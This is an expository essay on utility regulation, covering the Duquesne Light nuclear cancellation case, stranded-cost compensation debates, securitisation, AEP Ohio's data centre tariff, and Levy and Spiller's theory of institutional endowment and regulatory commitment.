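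Under the "used and useful" test, regulators ask whether an asset is serving customers now, so shareholders bear the cost of bad luck as well as bad management. The test dates from when regulators based rates on the fair value of assets. Owners then had a possible gain to offset this risk, because if a plant became worth more than it had cost, they earned a return on the higher value.

Problems arise when a regulator combines the used-and-useful test with a rate base that never rises above original cost. The table gives the first year's return, at 8%, on £1,000m of prudent investment:

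| Rule | Plant turns out to be worth £1,300m | Plant never enters service |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value | £104m | £0 |
| Prudent investment | £80m | £80m |
| Original cost, if used and useful | £80m | £0 |

Under the last rule the owners get at most £80m and may get nothing, so an 8% return no longer compensates them. If one plant in ten is abandoned and its owners recover nothing, the regulator has to allow about 9.5% on the plants that do open so that investors earn 8% on average over 20 years.

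### Four nuclear plants in Pennsylvania

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a rule of this kind in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). In 1967 Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined three other utilities in a plan to build seven large nuclear units. After the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island, demand for electricity and the outlook for nuclear power had changed, and in 1980 the partners cancelled four of the units. Duquesne Light had spent $34.7m on the cancelled units and Pennsylvania Power $9.6m.

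The state commission investigated and cleared the companies, finding that their forecasts had been reasonable in 1967, that nobody could have predicted what followed, and that they had stopped work at the right time. The commission let Duquesne recover the money over ten years at about $3.5m a year, with no return on the unpaid balance. This compromise would already have left shareholders with over 40% of the loss, because the payments were worth about $20m when discounted at 11.64%, the overall return the commission allowed Duquesne.

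The commission issued that order in January 1983, after a law of 30 December 1982 had barred electricity companies from charging for a plant until it was used and useful. The law applied to cases still in progress. The commission thought it permitted the ten-year repayment, but Pennsylvania's highest court disagreed, and the companies recovered nothing for the four plants.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that outcome. Duquesne had a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion and an allowed return on shareholders' equity of 16.14%. Losing the repayments would reduce its annual revenue allowance by only 0.4%. The companies complained that the state had inserted a test from one system of regulation into another, but they did not claim that this threatened their finances. After *Hope*, a complaint about method alone was not enough to overturn the rates.

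The Court also assumed that the commission made up for the extra risk by allowing shareholders a higher return. Cudahy (1991), in *Shedding Light on Duquesne*, highlights this suggestion, which the Court made in a footnote and Kolbe and Tye had examined in an earlier article. A higher return can compensate investors if they receive it before they know which plants will fail. Pennsylvania had refused a return on a failed project before, so Duquesne's shareholders had known for some time that it might do so again, and their 16.14% return may have included some compensation for that risk. They had less reason to expect a law, passed two years after the cancellation, that also denied them repayment of the principal. A premium that starts after such a law compensates investors only for future losses.

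*Duquesne* did leave investors two arguments for later cases. The Court warned that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors bore the losses from bad projects but missed the gains from good ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, added that judging whether a return is fair may require counting all the capital the company prudently invested, including what the regulator excluded.

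In October 1985 Pennsylvania's legislature reversed itself and authorised the commission to let companies recover prudent spending on cancelled plants, but the change came too late for Duquesne and Pennsylvania Power. The Court's opinion does not record the legislators' motives, though a state that wanted utilities to keep investing would have had good reason to make this change.

### The $19 billion

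Duquesne's loss was small compared with those of companies that finished their plants. Utilities had started many nuclear projects in the 1970s, when oil was expensive and forecasters expected demand for electricity to grow fast. According to Guthrie (2005), in *Regulating Infrastructure*, many of these plants opened only in the late 1980s, often far over budget, and by then neither the forecast high oil prices nor the demand had materialised. State regulators let the companies recover only part of the cost. Guthrie, citing Thomas Lyon and John Mayo, puts the total disallowance at about $19 billion.

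A regulator could reach such a decision in two ways. It could find that the managers had wasted money, which fails the prudence test. Or it could find that the plant was bigger than customers needed, so part of it was not "used and useful" even if the managers had done nothing wrong. Pennsylvania had already taken the second approach with Philadelphia Electric, allowing the company depreciation but no return on some of its excess capacity.

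Guthrie reports that utilities then canceled many plans for further nuclear plants, and treats this as evidence that investment depends on who bears the risk. The disallowances probably discouraged companies, but demand was also growing slowly and construction costs were rising, so many projects would have made little sense under any regulator. The Pennsylvania partners abandoned their four units in 1980, before the state passed the law that made them bear the whole loss.

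### A promise broken or enforced

The case against the regulators starts with the duty to serve. A utility cannot wait to see whether demand appears, because the law requires it to have enough capacity when it does. In the early 1970s that seemed to mean building large plants. If the plants had been cheap to build, customers would have benefited, since shareholders earn a return only on what a plant cost. Making shareholders pay when the plants turned out to be expensive or unnecessary gave them a risk with no matching reward. The timing also looks suspicious, since the disallowances came in years of spare capacity, when Blackmon and Zeckhauser thought regulators' commitment was weakest.

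Defenders of the regulators answer that the promise never covered wasteful spending. The possibility of a disallowance is one of the few incentives a company under rate-of-return regulation has to control its costs. If regulators had passed every overrun on to customers, managers would have learned that they could spend what they liked. On this view, the disallowances enforced the customers' side of the compact and did not threaten competent companies.

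The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the disallowances alone, because an opportunistic regulator and an honest one could both justify disallowing the costs of an expensive, badly run project. Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, looked instead at how American electric utilities invested afterwards. Their comparison is possible because one commission often regulates several companies.

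Suppose a state commission regulates two utilities and refuses to let the first recover £500m of its investment. The first will probably invest less whatever the commission's motive, because it has lost money and its lenders are nervous, so its behaviour is little evidence of what that motive was. The second has lost no money, but it can still learn from how the commission treated the first. If it thinks the commission used an excuse to take sunk investment, it should expect the same treatment and cut back too. If it thinks the commission punished bad management, and it trusts its own managers, it has no reason to change its plans.

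Lyon and Mayo found that companies with a disallowance invested less afterward, while other companies in the same state generally did not. They concluded that most of the disallowances were punishment for poor management, not opportunism by regulators.

This is good evidence that the 1980s did not destroy investors' trust in state regulation as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the regulators' motives, because the test reflects what neighbouring companies believed, and they may have believed that the commission would be harsh only about nuclear plants. A company that believed this could build gas turbines instead, and its total investment might hardly change. The duty to serve also limits how far a worried utility can cut back. And a company that had long expected harsh treatment would have reduced its plans before its neighbour was penalised, so it would show no new reaction.

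The cancelled Pennsylvania plants do not fit the punishment account, because the state's own investigation had found the companies prudent throughout. The legislature still made their shareholders bear the entire loss. Prudence had been the companies' best defence before the commission, but under *Hope* it did not entitle Duquesne to recover an investment that made up only 1.9% of its rate base.

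## Who pays for stranded assets

Duquesne lost its money on unfinished plants, but in the 1990s American governments also put working power stations and telephone networks at financial risk by opening monopoly markets to competitors. If customers switched to a cheaper supplier, the original company could not move its plant elsewhere. Stranded costs are past investments that a company can no longer recover because rules, markets or demand have changed. Utilities argued that the regulatory compact entitled them to compensation, and their opponents replied that no regulator had promised any.

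### How competition strands a plant

*Stranded Costs, Takings, and the Law and Economics of Implicit Contracts* (Brennan and Boyd, 1996) recounts how electricity law and technology changed at about the same time. A 1978 law, PURPA, required utilities to buy power from certain small independent producers if it cost no more than generating it themselves. The law showed that a company could run a power station without owning the grid, though competition was not its main purpose. Meanwhile, new gas-fired plants could be efficient at a smaller size. In 1992 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to open utilities' transmission lines to independent generators, and California and other states soon planned to let ordinary customers choose their supplier.

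Suppose the £1,000m plant is ten years old when competition arrives. It has earned £161.9m a year, as planned, and its owner still has £683m of the investment to recover. New gas-fired plants can supply the same electricity for £115m a year, including construction and fuel. If the old plant matches that price, it earns £55m a year above its running costs. Over the remaining ten years that is worth £369m, so the stranded cost is £314m.

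The old plant should still stay open, since it costs £60m a year to run and a new one would cost £115m a year in total. Competition's only effect in this example is to transfer £46.9m a year from the owner to customers. Any gain for the economy has to come from elsewhere, such as better-run plants or wiser decisions about what to build next. Brennan and Boyd remark that most of the argument over stranded costs was about fairness.

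Estimates of stranded costs for the whole electric utility industry ranged from $34 billion to $210 billion, and the top figure exceeded the value of all shareholders' equity in the industry. These costs included expensive power stations, nuclear plants that utilities had built but did not use, conservation programmes, and long-term contracts with independent producers, most of which PURPA had forced utilities to sign.

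The Telecommunications Act of 1996 created a similar problem for local telephone companies by making them lease parts of their networks to rivals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told states to base the charge on what an efficient network would cost now, not on what the company had paid. The telephone line in Bouvard and Jullien's model cost £1,000 and needed to earn £190 a year. If the same line would now cost only £600, the charge falls to 60 + 0.13 × 600 = £138, and the owner is £52 a year short on every line it leases.

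### Whether the state had made a contract

Sidak and Spulber (1996), in *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*, argue in detail for compensation. They treat the compact as a genuine contract, which a state breaks if it lets competitors into a territory it reserved for one utility. The state then owes the utility the earnings that investors expected under regulation, minus what they can expect under competition. For the plant above, the difference is £314m.

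They concede that no single document contains this contract, so they assemble it from statutes, commission decisions and public hearings. They trace the idea back to an 1837 Supreme Court case about a toll bridge in Boston. In *The Takings Clause and Improvident Regulatory Bargains*, a 1999 review of the book that grew out of their article, Hovenkamp thinks the case supports the opposite conclusion. Massachusetts had chartered a company to build the Charles River Bridge and collect tolls. Four decades later it chartered a second bridge nearby, which would become toll-free within six years. The first bridge's owners claimed an implied monopoly, but the Court refused to recognise one because nothing in a public grant "passes by implication".

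Where a charter did contain a monopoly clause, the courts enforced it. New York had promised the owners of a bridge at Binghamton that nobody else could build one within two miles, and the Supreme Court ruled that the promise bound the state. Hovenkamp concludes that utility investors are entitled only to what they explicitly bargained for.

The utilities' own behaviour supports this reading. Boyd (1996), in *The "Regulatory Compact" and Implicit Contracts*, notes that utilities often made customers sign up for a minimum term or pay a charge for leaving, which they would hardly have needed if the law already guaranteed recovery. Michaels, in *Stranded Investments, Stranded Intellectuals*, reports that the phrase "regulatory compact" first appeared in a legal decision in 1983. This is weaker evidence, because a treatise that Sidak and Spulber cite had already described the idea of an implied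 contract in 1942.

Boyd also considers the possibility that the parties made a contract without thinking about competition. A court would then ask what they would have agreed, and a sensible agreement gives each risk to whoever can best foresee it, insure against it or adapt to it. Boyd thinks this was mostly the utilities, which understood generating technology better than regulators did and could change their building plans. Brennan and Boyd acknowledge that competition also depended on politics, which state regulators may have been better at predicting. But much of the push for competition came from the federal government, and it is unclear whether states or utilities could better predict that.

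On this reasoning, any compensation should be partial, so that utilities still have a reason to avoid doubtful investments but don't have to fear exploitation once they have built. Boyd finds a precedent in natural gas, where FERC's starting point was to split the cost of pipelines' burdensome purchase contracts evenly between customers and shareholders. Utilities have the strongest claim to compensation for the contracts that PURPA imposed on them, and a weaker claim for plants they chose to build.

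Michaels argues that most of the nuclear plants were the utilities' own choice. Almost all the stranded nuclear investment came from 34 plants that opened after 1984. Their owners started them, or committed to finishing them, after growth in demand slowed in the early 1970s. Between 1974 and 1981 the industry cancelled 108,000 megawatts of other projects. Investors still did well from 1977 to 1991, when a sample of 81 utilities returned 13.3% a year, against 13.2% for the S&P 500, and their shares were less risky than the market.

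Boyd suggests that such returns may already have compensated shareholders for the risk of competition. The returns are inconclusive because they also depend on interest rates and luck, and they are little guide to which risks investors were considering when they bought. Sidak and Spulber think it unlikely that the disallowances of the 1980s led anyone to expect deregulation.

### Competition as a taking of property

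Sidak and Spulber also argue that, even without a contract, a government may be taking a utility's property if it admits competitors but leaves the utility with its old duties. It would then owe the utility just compensation under the U.S. Constitution. Suppose a telephone company must charge every household £100 a year, although serving one costs £50 in town and £150 in the countryside. A newcomer that serves only the town can charge £60. The company loses the town customers whose payments covered its rural losses, but it still has to serve the countryside at £100.

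In a comment also titled *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*, the federal appeals judge Stephen Williams (1996) doubts that the old company would be at a disadvantage and asks why it might not be well placed to compete with newcomers. His argument is strongest for a company with an established network and millions of customers. It is weaker for the owner of the £1,000m plant, who can undercut any new plant and still lose £314m, because a price that beats the competition may not repay the original investment. Williams also wanted regulators to check that an investment had been prudent before a utility recovered its cost.

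Baumol and Merrill (1997) defended the FCC's use of current costs, although Baumol had earlier joined Sidak in arguing for compensating electric utilities. They read the *Market Street Railway* decision of 1945 as ruling out claims for value lost to deregulation. They also argued that the 1996 Act gave local telephone companies something in return by letting them enter the long-distance market.

In *Givings, Takings, and the Fallacy of Forward-Looking Costs* (1997), Sidak and Spulber answer their critics by arguing that *Market Street Railway* does not excuse a government from paying for losses caused by its own change of policy. Those losses are hard to separate from others, since San Francisco's publicly owned streetcars had contributed to the railway's troubles, and new technology contributed to the utilities' losses in the 1990s. Sidak and Spulber are more convincing when they argue that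 permission to enter the long-distance market is a poor substitute for payment, because ordinary companies can already enter new markets. They also call a further review of prudence unnecessary and undesirable, which is harder to accept given what Michaels reports about the nuclear plants.

They also limited their claim to companies that could show that they had a regulatory contract, that they had invested in reliance on it, and that their expected revenue had fallen because the state removed barriers to entry. A company that had merely profited from a state-run cartel would get nothing.

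### Whether paying keeps promises credible

Finally, Sidak and Spulber argue that compensation would keep investors willing to trust the state's promises. They add that the state can afford it, just as a business can sometimes break a contract for a better deal, pay damages and still come out ahead. They expect competition to bring enough savings to pay the old investors and lower prices too.

This works only if competition makes the industry more efficient. With the £1,000m plant, customers save only what the owner loses, so full compensation would leave bills unchanged for ten years. Michaels also points out that supporters of compensation had not estimated how much refusing it would raise utilities' cost of capital.

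It is also hard to decide how much compensation to pay. Sidak and Spulber would base it on the losses expected when competition begins, while Hovenkamp would wait to see the actual losses. By 1998 several utilities had sold plants for more than book value, and some plants in Massachusetts sold for six times book value. If the owner of the £1,000m plant received £314m in compensation and then sold the plant for £700m, it would get £1,014m in total, when it had only £683m left to recover.

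Brennan and Boyd offer a more political reason to pay. Utilities that expect to lose from competition will use their influence to block it, and compensation removes their motive. By this reasoning, a government should pay more to companies with more political power, regardless of what it promised them. Paying on this basis may help get a reform passed, but it would not reassure an investor without influence.

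### Winstar and Verizon

In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held the federal government liable for breaking promises to companies it regulated. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, regulators let the buyers count "supervisory goodwill" towards the capital they were legally required to hold. This goodwill was roughly the amount by which a failed bank's debts exceeded its assets. In 1989 Congress largely ended this practice. Three of the banks then fell short of the requirements, and the government seized two of them.

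Seven justices agreed that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The leading opinion read the contracts as a promise to bear the cost to the banks if Congress changed the rules, not as a promise that Congress would leave the rules alone. A state can therefore make a binding promise to investors without giving up its power to legislate.

Sidak and Spulber cite *Winstar* as support for the idea of a regulatory contract, while Hovenkamp cites it for the rule that courts read government promises narrowly. Both readings have some basis. The Court held the government liable for breaking a promise, but the banks in that case had written agreements with their regulators, and most utilities had nothing so specific.

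In *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's method for setting what telephone companies could charge competitors to lease parts of their networks. The companies had argued that the charges should reflect what they had actually spent, and that the FCC's method threatened to take their property without compensation. The Court found the constitutional claim premature because the companies had not shown that any actual charge was confiscatory, but a company could still challenge a particular charge as too low. The Court also rejected the comparison with the arbitrary switching between methods that it had warned about in *Duquesne*, because leasing parts of a network was a new market and no one had promised investors that regulators would use historical costs there.

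### What the electricity companies recovered

Electricity companies did much better, mainly through regulators and legislatures. FERC's Order 888, issued in April 1996, made utilities carry competitors' power on the same terms as their own. It also let them bill wholesale customers who left, using this formula:

exit charge = (expected yearly revenue from the customer − market value of the power) × years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer

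If a town had been paying $30m a year for power that the utility could resell for $22m, and the utility could have expected to keep the town as a customer for another five years, the town owed $8m for each of those years when it left, or $40m in total. FERC applied this rule to contracts signed by 11 July 1994 that did not already address stranded costs. Under later contracts, a utility could recover only what the contract explicitly provided.

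FERC estimated that only about 9% of stranded assets came under its jurisdiction, and the states dealt with the rest. Many states added a transition charge to electricity bills, which customers had to pay even if they changed supplier. Several also let utilities securitise this charge. The utility sells the right to collect it to a separate company, which issues bonds backed by the charge and passes the money to the utility. The state pledges not to reduce the charge, and the regulator adjusts it regularly to cover the bond payments.

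Securitisation is cheaper because lenders face very little risk. If customers repaid the £314m over ten years at the utility's 8%, they would pay £46.9m a year, compared with £42.7m with bonds at 6%. The utility gets its money at once and no longer depends on what future regulators decide. A state that cut the charge would be breaking an explicit pledge to bondholders. Sidak and Spulber hoped in 1997 that such bonds would restore investors' faith in the state. But if the state has overestimated the stranded cost, the mistake is very hard to undo.

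In late 1997 California's three large private utilities raised about $6 billion in this way. In Pennsylvania, a 1998 settlement allowed PECO, formerly Philadelphia Electric, to recover $5.26 billion. PECO issued $4 billion of bonds the following year.

California's utilities were to recover most of their remaining stranded costs from the gap between a frozen retail price and the cost of wholesale power. In 2000 wholesale prices rose far above the frozen price, so the utilities sold power at a loss. Pacific Gas and Electric, which had already collected billions for these costs, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

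### Fossil-fuel plants that close early

States have since used the same kind of bond for coal plants that close before customers have finished paying for them. New Mexico passed a law allowing this in 2019. Its largest electricity company left the San Juan coal plant in 2022 and issued about $343m of bonds in 2023 to cover its remaining investment and some of the costs of closure.

Two recent rulings by Ohio's Supreme Court also favoured recovery. One let Duke Energy Ohio raise its gas rates to recover roughly $29m tied to retiring underground propane caverns, according to Law360's *Ohio Justices Back $29M Duke Energy Gas Rate Increase*. Unlike Duquesne's cancelled units, the caverns had served customers since the late 1950s.

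In the other ruling, in April 2026, the court let AEP Ohio keep $74.5m it had collected from customers under a contract for the output of old power plants that are still running. Court News Ohio's *Customer Charges for Operating Older Power Plants Upheld* reports that the auditors had called the contract as a whole a bad deal for customers in a draft, but dropped that remark from the final version and found that the company had acted prudently. Keeping an old plant open can therefore also cost customers money, even though nobody records it as a stranded cost.

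### Making data centres pay in advance

AEP Ohio is also at the centre of a newer dispute, over assets it has not yet built. Central Ohio's peak demand was about 4,000 megawatts in 2023. The company had agreed to connect data centres that would add as much again by 2030, and developers were proposing another 30,000 megawatts, according to *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility's data center billing plan* (Evans 2025). AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres and in May 2024 asked for a special tariff, a set of prices and conditions for one class of customer. It wanted protection in case it built lines for data centres that never opened. The state's regulator approved a version of the plan in July 2025. PUCO (2025) said this was partly to protect other customers from the cost of underused investment.

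AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centres and expansions of 25 megawatts or more. A developer that cancels before the connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, repays everything the company has spent on building the connection. Once service begins, the contract runs for a build-up period of up to four years plus another eight, and the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less.

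This minimum is 85% of the contracted capacity for data centres of about 117 megawatts or more, so a 200-megawatt centre that uses only 100 megawatts pays for 170. The percentage is lower for smaller centres. A 30-megawatt centre pays for at least 19.25 megawatts, or 64%, and a 75-megawatt centre pays for at least 57.5, or 77%. Press reports usually give only the 85% figure. The minimum under the previous tariff was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

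A customer saves very little by leaving early. It can end the contract five years after the build-up period, but only by paying another three years of minimum charges, which it would have owed anyway. To protect itself against customer bankruptcies, the company also requires developers to provide security for half of all their minimum charges, unless they have strong credit ratings and plenty of cash. A developer with $200m in minimum charges, for example, must put up $100m unless it has top ratings and more than $1 billion in cash.

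When developers had to commit themselves, they signed contracts for only 5,642 of the 30,000 megawatts, according to WOWO, an Indiana radio station. If AEP Ohio had built for all 30,000, more than four-fifths of the new capacity would have had no committed user. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which opposes the tariff, says the original figure was speculative and counted some projects twice. If so, the tariff drove away less real business than the drop suggests, and the company had even more reason to ask for commitments before building.

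The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the tariff could send data centres to other states. But large projects have kept coming. In October 2026 AEP Ohio's parent company reported 84,000 megawatts of contracted large loads across all its states. Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, attributes most of the latest increase to a single 10,400-megawatt data centre in Ohio. Ohio could still be losing smaller projects, whose developers may find the security harder to provide.

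Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had backed a rival plan with lower minimum charges and easier exit, which would also have covered other heavy users of electricity. In September 2025 the regulator refused to reconsider its decision. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association then appealed to the state's Supreme Court, arguing that the tariff discriminates against heavy users (*OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff*, 2025). Scioto Post lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the challengers. The appeal was still before the court in March 2026.

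In April 2026 the regulator also approved a minimum monthly charge for new data centres on top of the tariff, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). An August order requires data centres that buy their power elsewhere to give 180 days' notice before returning to AEP Ohio's default supply. The company will use separate auctions to buy power for those that return, as The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026) reports. Sidak and Spulber had counted the duty to keep capacity ready for such a returning customer, or "prodigal son", among a utility's burdens.

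The tariff still leaves other customers with some risk, because the contracts are much shorter than the life of the equipment. If AEP Ohio writes off a new substation evenly over 40 years, 70% of its cost is still in the rate base when a 12-year contract ends. The data centre can then leave on three years' notice. Unless another customer needs the capacity, the regulator will have to decide whether households or shareholders pay for the rest.

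## Levy and Spiller's theory of institutional endowment

AEP Ohio and its opponents will probably both obey the regulator and the court hearing their dispute, but investors in many countries cannot rely on such compliance. Brian Levy of the World Bank and the economist Pablo Spiller studied telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to explain why privatised utilities do better in some countries than in others. They first used these cases in a 1993 World Bank paper, *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) concluded that very different regulatory procedures can work, as long as something stops the government from acting arbitrarily. The available restraints depend on the country's institutional endowment, meaning its existing political,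 judicial, administrative and social institutions.

### The five parts of an endowment

The endowment consists of the legislature and executive, the courts, informal norms, contending social interests, and administrative capacity.

The rules for the legislature and executive determine how many people have to agree before a law changes. In Britain one party usually controls both parliament and the ministries. Spiller and Tommasi note that a Labour government easily merged the electricity and gas regulators, even though the electricity regulator objected. In the United States the president seldom has full control over legislation, so such a change would be harder.

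An investor also needs judges who will rule against the government. Their independence depends partly on the legislature, because judges are more cautious when a government can easily reverse their rulings or punish them. Spiller and Tommasi cite a finding that Argentina's Supreme Court was much more likely to overturn a provincial government's decision than the national government's.

Informal norms are customs that restrain officials without legal penalty. For example, a minister may leave a regulator's decision alone simply because previous ministers did. Contending social interests are the groups that stand to gain or lose from regulation, and the balance of power between them. Dhaher (2013), in *Telecommunications regulation and the institutional foundation of the Palestinian Authority*, summarises what Levy and Spiller found in Argentina and the Philippines. Businesses that had backed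 the winning side earned high profits and those that had backed its rivals got nothing, so investors there had to worry about every change of government.

Administrative capacity is the civil service's ability to carry out regulation. To run a price cap, a regulator has to forecast a company's costs several years ahead and check the figures the company supplies. That takes accountants and economists, and a small country may not have enough of them.

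### Why governance comes before price rules

Levy and Spiller separate regulatory incentives from regulatory governance. Regulatory incentives are the rules on prices, such as a price cap or rate-of-return regulation, and on entry, subsidies and interconnection (the linking of one company's network to another's). Regulatory governance is the set of mechanisms that limit a regulator's discretion and settle disputes about those limits, such as a company's right to appeal to a court.

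Levy and Spiller's central claim is that the choice of price rule makes little difference until governance is credible. Suppose the owner of the £1,000m power plant works under a price cap and could spend £30m on an upgrade that lowers running costs by £10m a year. If the owner expects the regulator to leave the cap alone for five years, the savings are worth £39.9m at a discount rate of 8%, and the owner goes ahead. If the owner expects the regulator to take the savings after two years, they are worth only £17.8m, and the upgrade is not worth making. The written rule may be the same five-year cap in both cases.

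The separation is not complete, because prices can partly make up for poor governance, as Argentina's high initial telephone prices did.

### Three restraints that must work together

Credible governance requires limits on what the regulator may decide, limits on changing the system of regulation, and institutions that enforce both. If any of these is missing, the others add little credibility.

Jamaica's licences under a 1966 law did not limit the regulators' discretion, and Spiller and Tommasi judge them a total failure as a restraint. In Pennsylvania, the problem was that the legislature changed the system by rewriting the law during Duquesne's case. In Azurix's account of its water concession, the weak point was enforcement. The company said the Province of Buenos Aires had promised in writing to adjust prices and build waterworks, then did neither. Azurix turned to international arbitration.

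Countries can restrain regulators in different ways. American regulatory laws tend to be vague, but an agency must announce its proposals and consider submissions from interested parties, and the courts can review its decisions. These procedures also help legislators supervise the agency without watching it constantly, because aggrieved companies and consumer groups will complain to them.

The same procedures would restrain a British government less, since it could use its majority in parliament to rewrite them. Britain therefore put its price caps into the companies' licences. A licence has roughly the force of a contract, so the government usually needs the company's consent to change it. This works only if the licence is specific and the courts treat it as binding on the government.

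### Commitment against flexibility

Limits that prevent a regulator from exploiting a company can also prevent useful changes. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications* describes this as a tension in any system of utility regulation between committing to stable rules and responding to new circumstances.

Chile's electricity law of 1982 is an example of a rigid rule. It requires retail prices to include a fixed 10% return on assets, after inflation. On a rate base of £1,000m, this would be £100m a year. If investors would accept 7%, customers pay £30m a year too much. If interest rates rise and investors need 12%, they will stop building. A regulator with discretion could set 7% or 12% as conditions required, but could also set 3% once the plants were running.

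A flexible regulatory system is better where a country's institutions can tell useful discretion from abuse, because price caps and other incentive schemes require a regulator to exercise judgement. Without such institutions, the realistic alternative to a rigid rule may be no investment at all.

If investors trusted the regulator, customers of the £1,000m plant could pay just the £161.9m a year it needs. The electricity is worth £200m a year to them, so they would be £38.1m a year better off. If investors trust only a contract that fixes the plant's revenue at £175m a year for 20 years, customers pay £13.1m a year more than necessary and do not benefit if fuel becomes cheaper. They are still £25m a year better off than if nobody builds the plant.

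Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, defend Jamaica's later telephone licences as a "second-best" arrangement, a practical response to the institutions the country had. Critics disliked the licences' tight monopoly, lack of administrative discretion and high guaranteed return.

A rigid rule that is too generous can become a liability. Spiller warned in 1992 that Jamaica's very high return and long monopoly might together give a future government a reason to renegotiate. New technology adds to the pressure to renegotiate. If it makes competition possible in a market that a licence reserves for one company, the regulator may have to buy that company out before customers can benefit.

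### From endowment to regulation

Levy and Spiller arranged these choices as a decision tree, which Dhaher reproduces. In outline, a government would have to work through three questions.

In Levy and Spiller's theory, the first question about a country is whether anyone can enforce a promise against its government. Independent courts are the most obvious enforcers. If the country lacks them, an international commitment may serve instead, such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on telecommunications. Without either, private investors have no reason to believe any rule, however well designed, and state ownership may be the only feasible choice.

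If a government's promise to investors can be enforced, the government has to decide whether to put it in a statute or a licence. A statute may be enough if several parties or branches of government would have to agree to change it. If one party can change the law by itself, a licence with the force of a contract is safer.

Finally, the government has to consider how capable its civil service is. A strong civil service can run a flexible system that responds to new costs and technologies, but a country with a weak one does better with simple rules that need little judgement.

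Britain and Jamaica differ only on the last question, the strength of the civil service. Both have courts that uphold contracts and a parliament that one party can usually control, so both regulated through licences. Britain, with its stronger civil service, could run price caps with periodic reviews and a procedure for amending licences. Jamaica instead guaranteed its telephone company a return within a fixed range.

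Dhaher applied Levy and Spiller's decision tree to unstable states, including the Palestinian Authority. Where the government controls the key decisions and the courts may not be impartial, the only options are a state monopoly or a licence with an international guarantee. Copying Britain's regulatory system would not help such a state, because the state could not also copy Britain's courts and civil service.

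### Regulation as a bargain among politicians

Spiller and Tommasi treat regulation as a bargain among politicians who disagree and take turns in power, whereas the discussion so far has treated the government as a single player making promises to a company. Their approach helps explain why politicians would accept limits on their own power. They may do so to keep their opponents from using that power later.

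Suppose that two parties have equal chances of winning each election. One wants electricity to sell for £20 per megawatt-hour less than it costs to supply, and the other wants it to sell for £20 more, to encourage building. The cost averages £100, but in any term it is equally likely to be £10 higher or £10 lower. Each party measures its dissatisfaction by squaring the gap between the actual price and the price it wants. The table gives the average result for each party, and adds a case where costs vary by £30:

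| Arrangement | Costs vary by £10 | Costs vary by £30 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties cooperate and the price follows cost | 400 | 400 |
| Price fixed at £100 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Party in office sets the price | 800 | 800 |

Cooperation is best for both parties in either case. But the party in office can always do better for one term by setting its own preferred price. If this ended cooperation for good, a party would keep cooperating only if it valued each term at least half as much as the one before. Politicians who expect to be out of office soon may not be that patient.

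If cooperation fails, the parties must choose between a fixed price and a price that changes with the government. A contract that tied the price to cost would be better than either, but a court can enforce it only if it can verify the cost. In this example, the fixed price is better when costs vary by less than £20, which is how far each party's preferred price lies from the cost of supply. This illustrates Spiller and Tommasi's more general condition that rigid rules emerge when politicians disagree by more than economic conditions vary. They think early utility regulation met this condition because the main dispute was over who should pay, and technology mattered less.

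They name six features of a political system that favour cooperation. Cooperation is easier when few politicians have power over the decision, when the same people deal with one another for many years, and when they can see what the others are doing. It also helps to have a strong court or civil service to enforce the bargain, and a settled place to negotiate, such as an effective legislature. The last feature is that nobody has much to gain right away from cheating.

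The parties could also hand the decision to an official whose views lie halfway between theirs. In the example, this official would set the price at the cost of supply every term, and each party would be as well off as under cooperation. The difficulty is keeping the official independent. Spiller and Tommasi argue that truly independent agencies need a system of divided powers, because a government that controls parliament can shorten a regulator's term or abolish the agency.

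An investor should therefore find out whether the opposition, as well as the government, supports the arrangement. But the example assumes that one party wants high prices, and the model leaves out the danger that both want low ones. In that case, the parties could cooperate to hold up the company, and the features that help politicians keep their bargains would not protect its shareholders.

### Measuring an endowment in advance

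To test the theory, researchers have to assess a country's endowment before they know how much companies invested there. Otherwise they may judge the courts strong because investors came. Spiller and Tommasi concede that identifying the relevant features is difficult and requires close study of each country's politics. Sources differ even on what an endowment includes. *Institutional Factors*, an entry in the Regulation Body of Knowledge's online glossary, includes social cohesion, while Dhaher's summary leaves out contending interests.

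The same feature can also have opposing effects. Politicians cooperate more easily when only a few hold power, but dividing power among more of them makes courts and agencies more independent. Unless researchers decide beforehand which effect is stronger, they can explain either success or failure after the fact.

Spiller and Tommasi point to a statistical study by Witold Henisz that linked institutions to infrastructure investment in 129 countries between 1815 and 1998. Dhaher cites statistical evidence that direct investment in fragile states depends on how effective the government is, not on whether people consider it legitimate. Both fit the idea that institutions matter to investors, but neither tests whether the decision tree picks the right form of regulation for a given country.

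### What five cases can support

With five countries and an endowment of five parts, almost any pattern in the results has several possible explanations. Britain is an awkward case. In *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) report that investment jumped there even though it had little experience of regulating utilities and no constitutional protection against government discretion. The theory can attribute this to the licences, but someone looking only at the constitution would have predicted a fall in investment.

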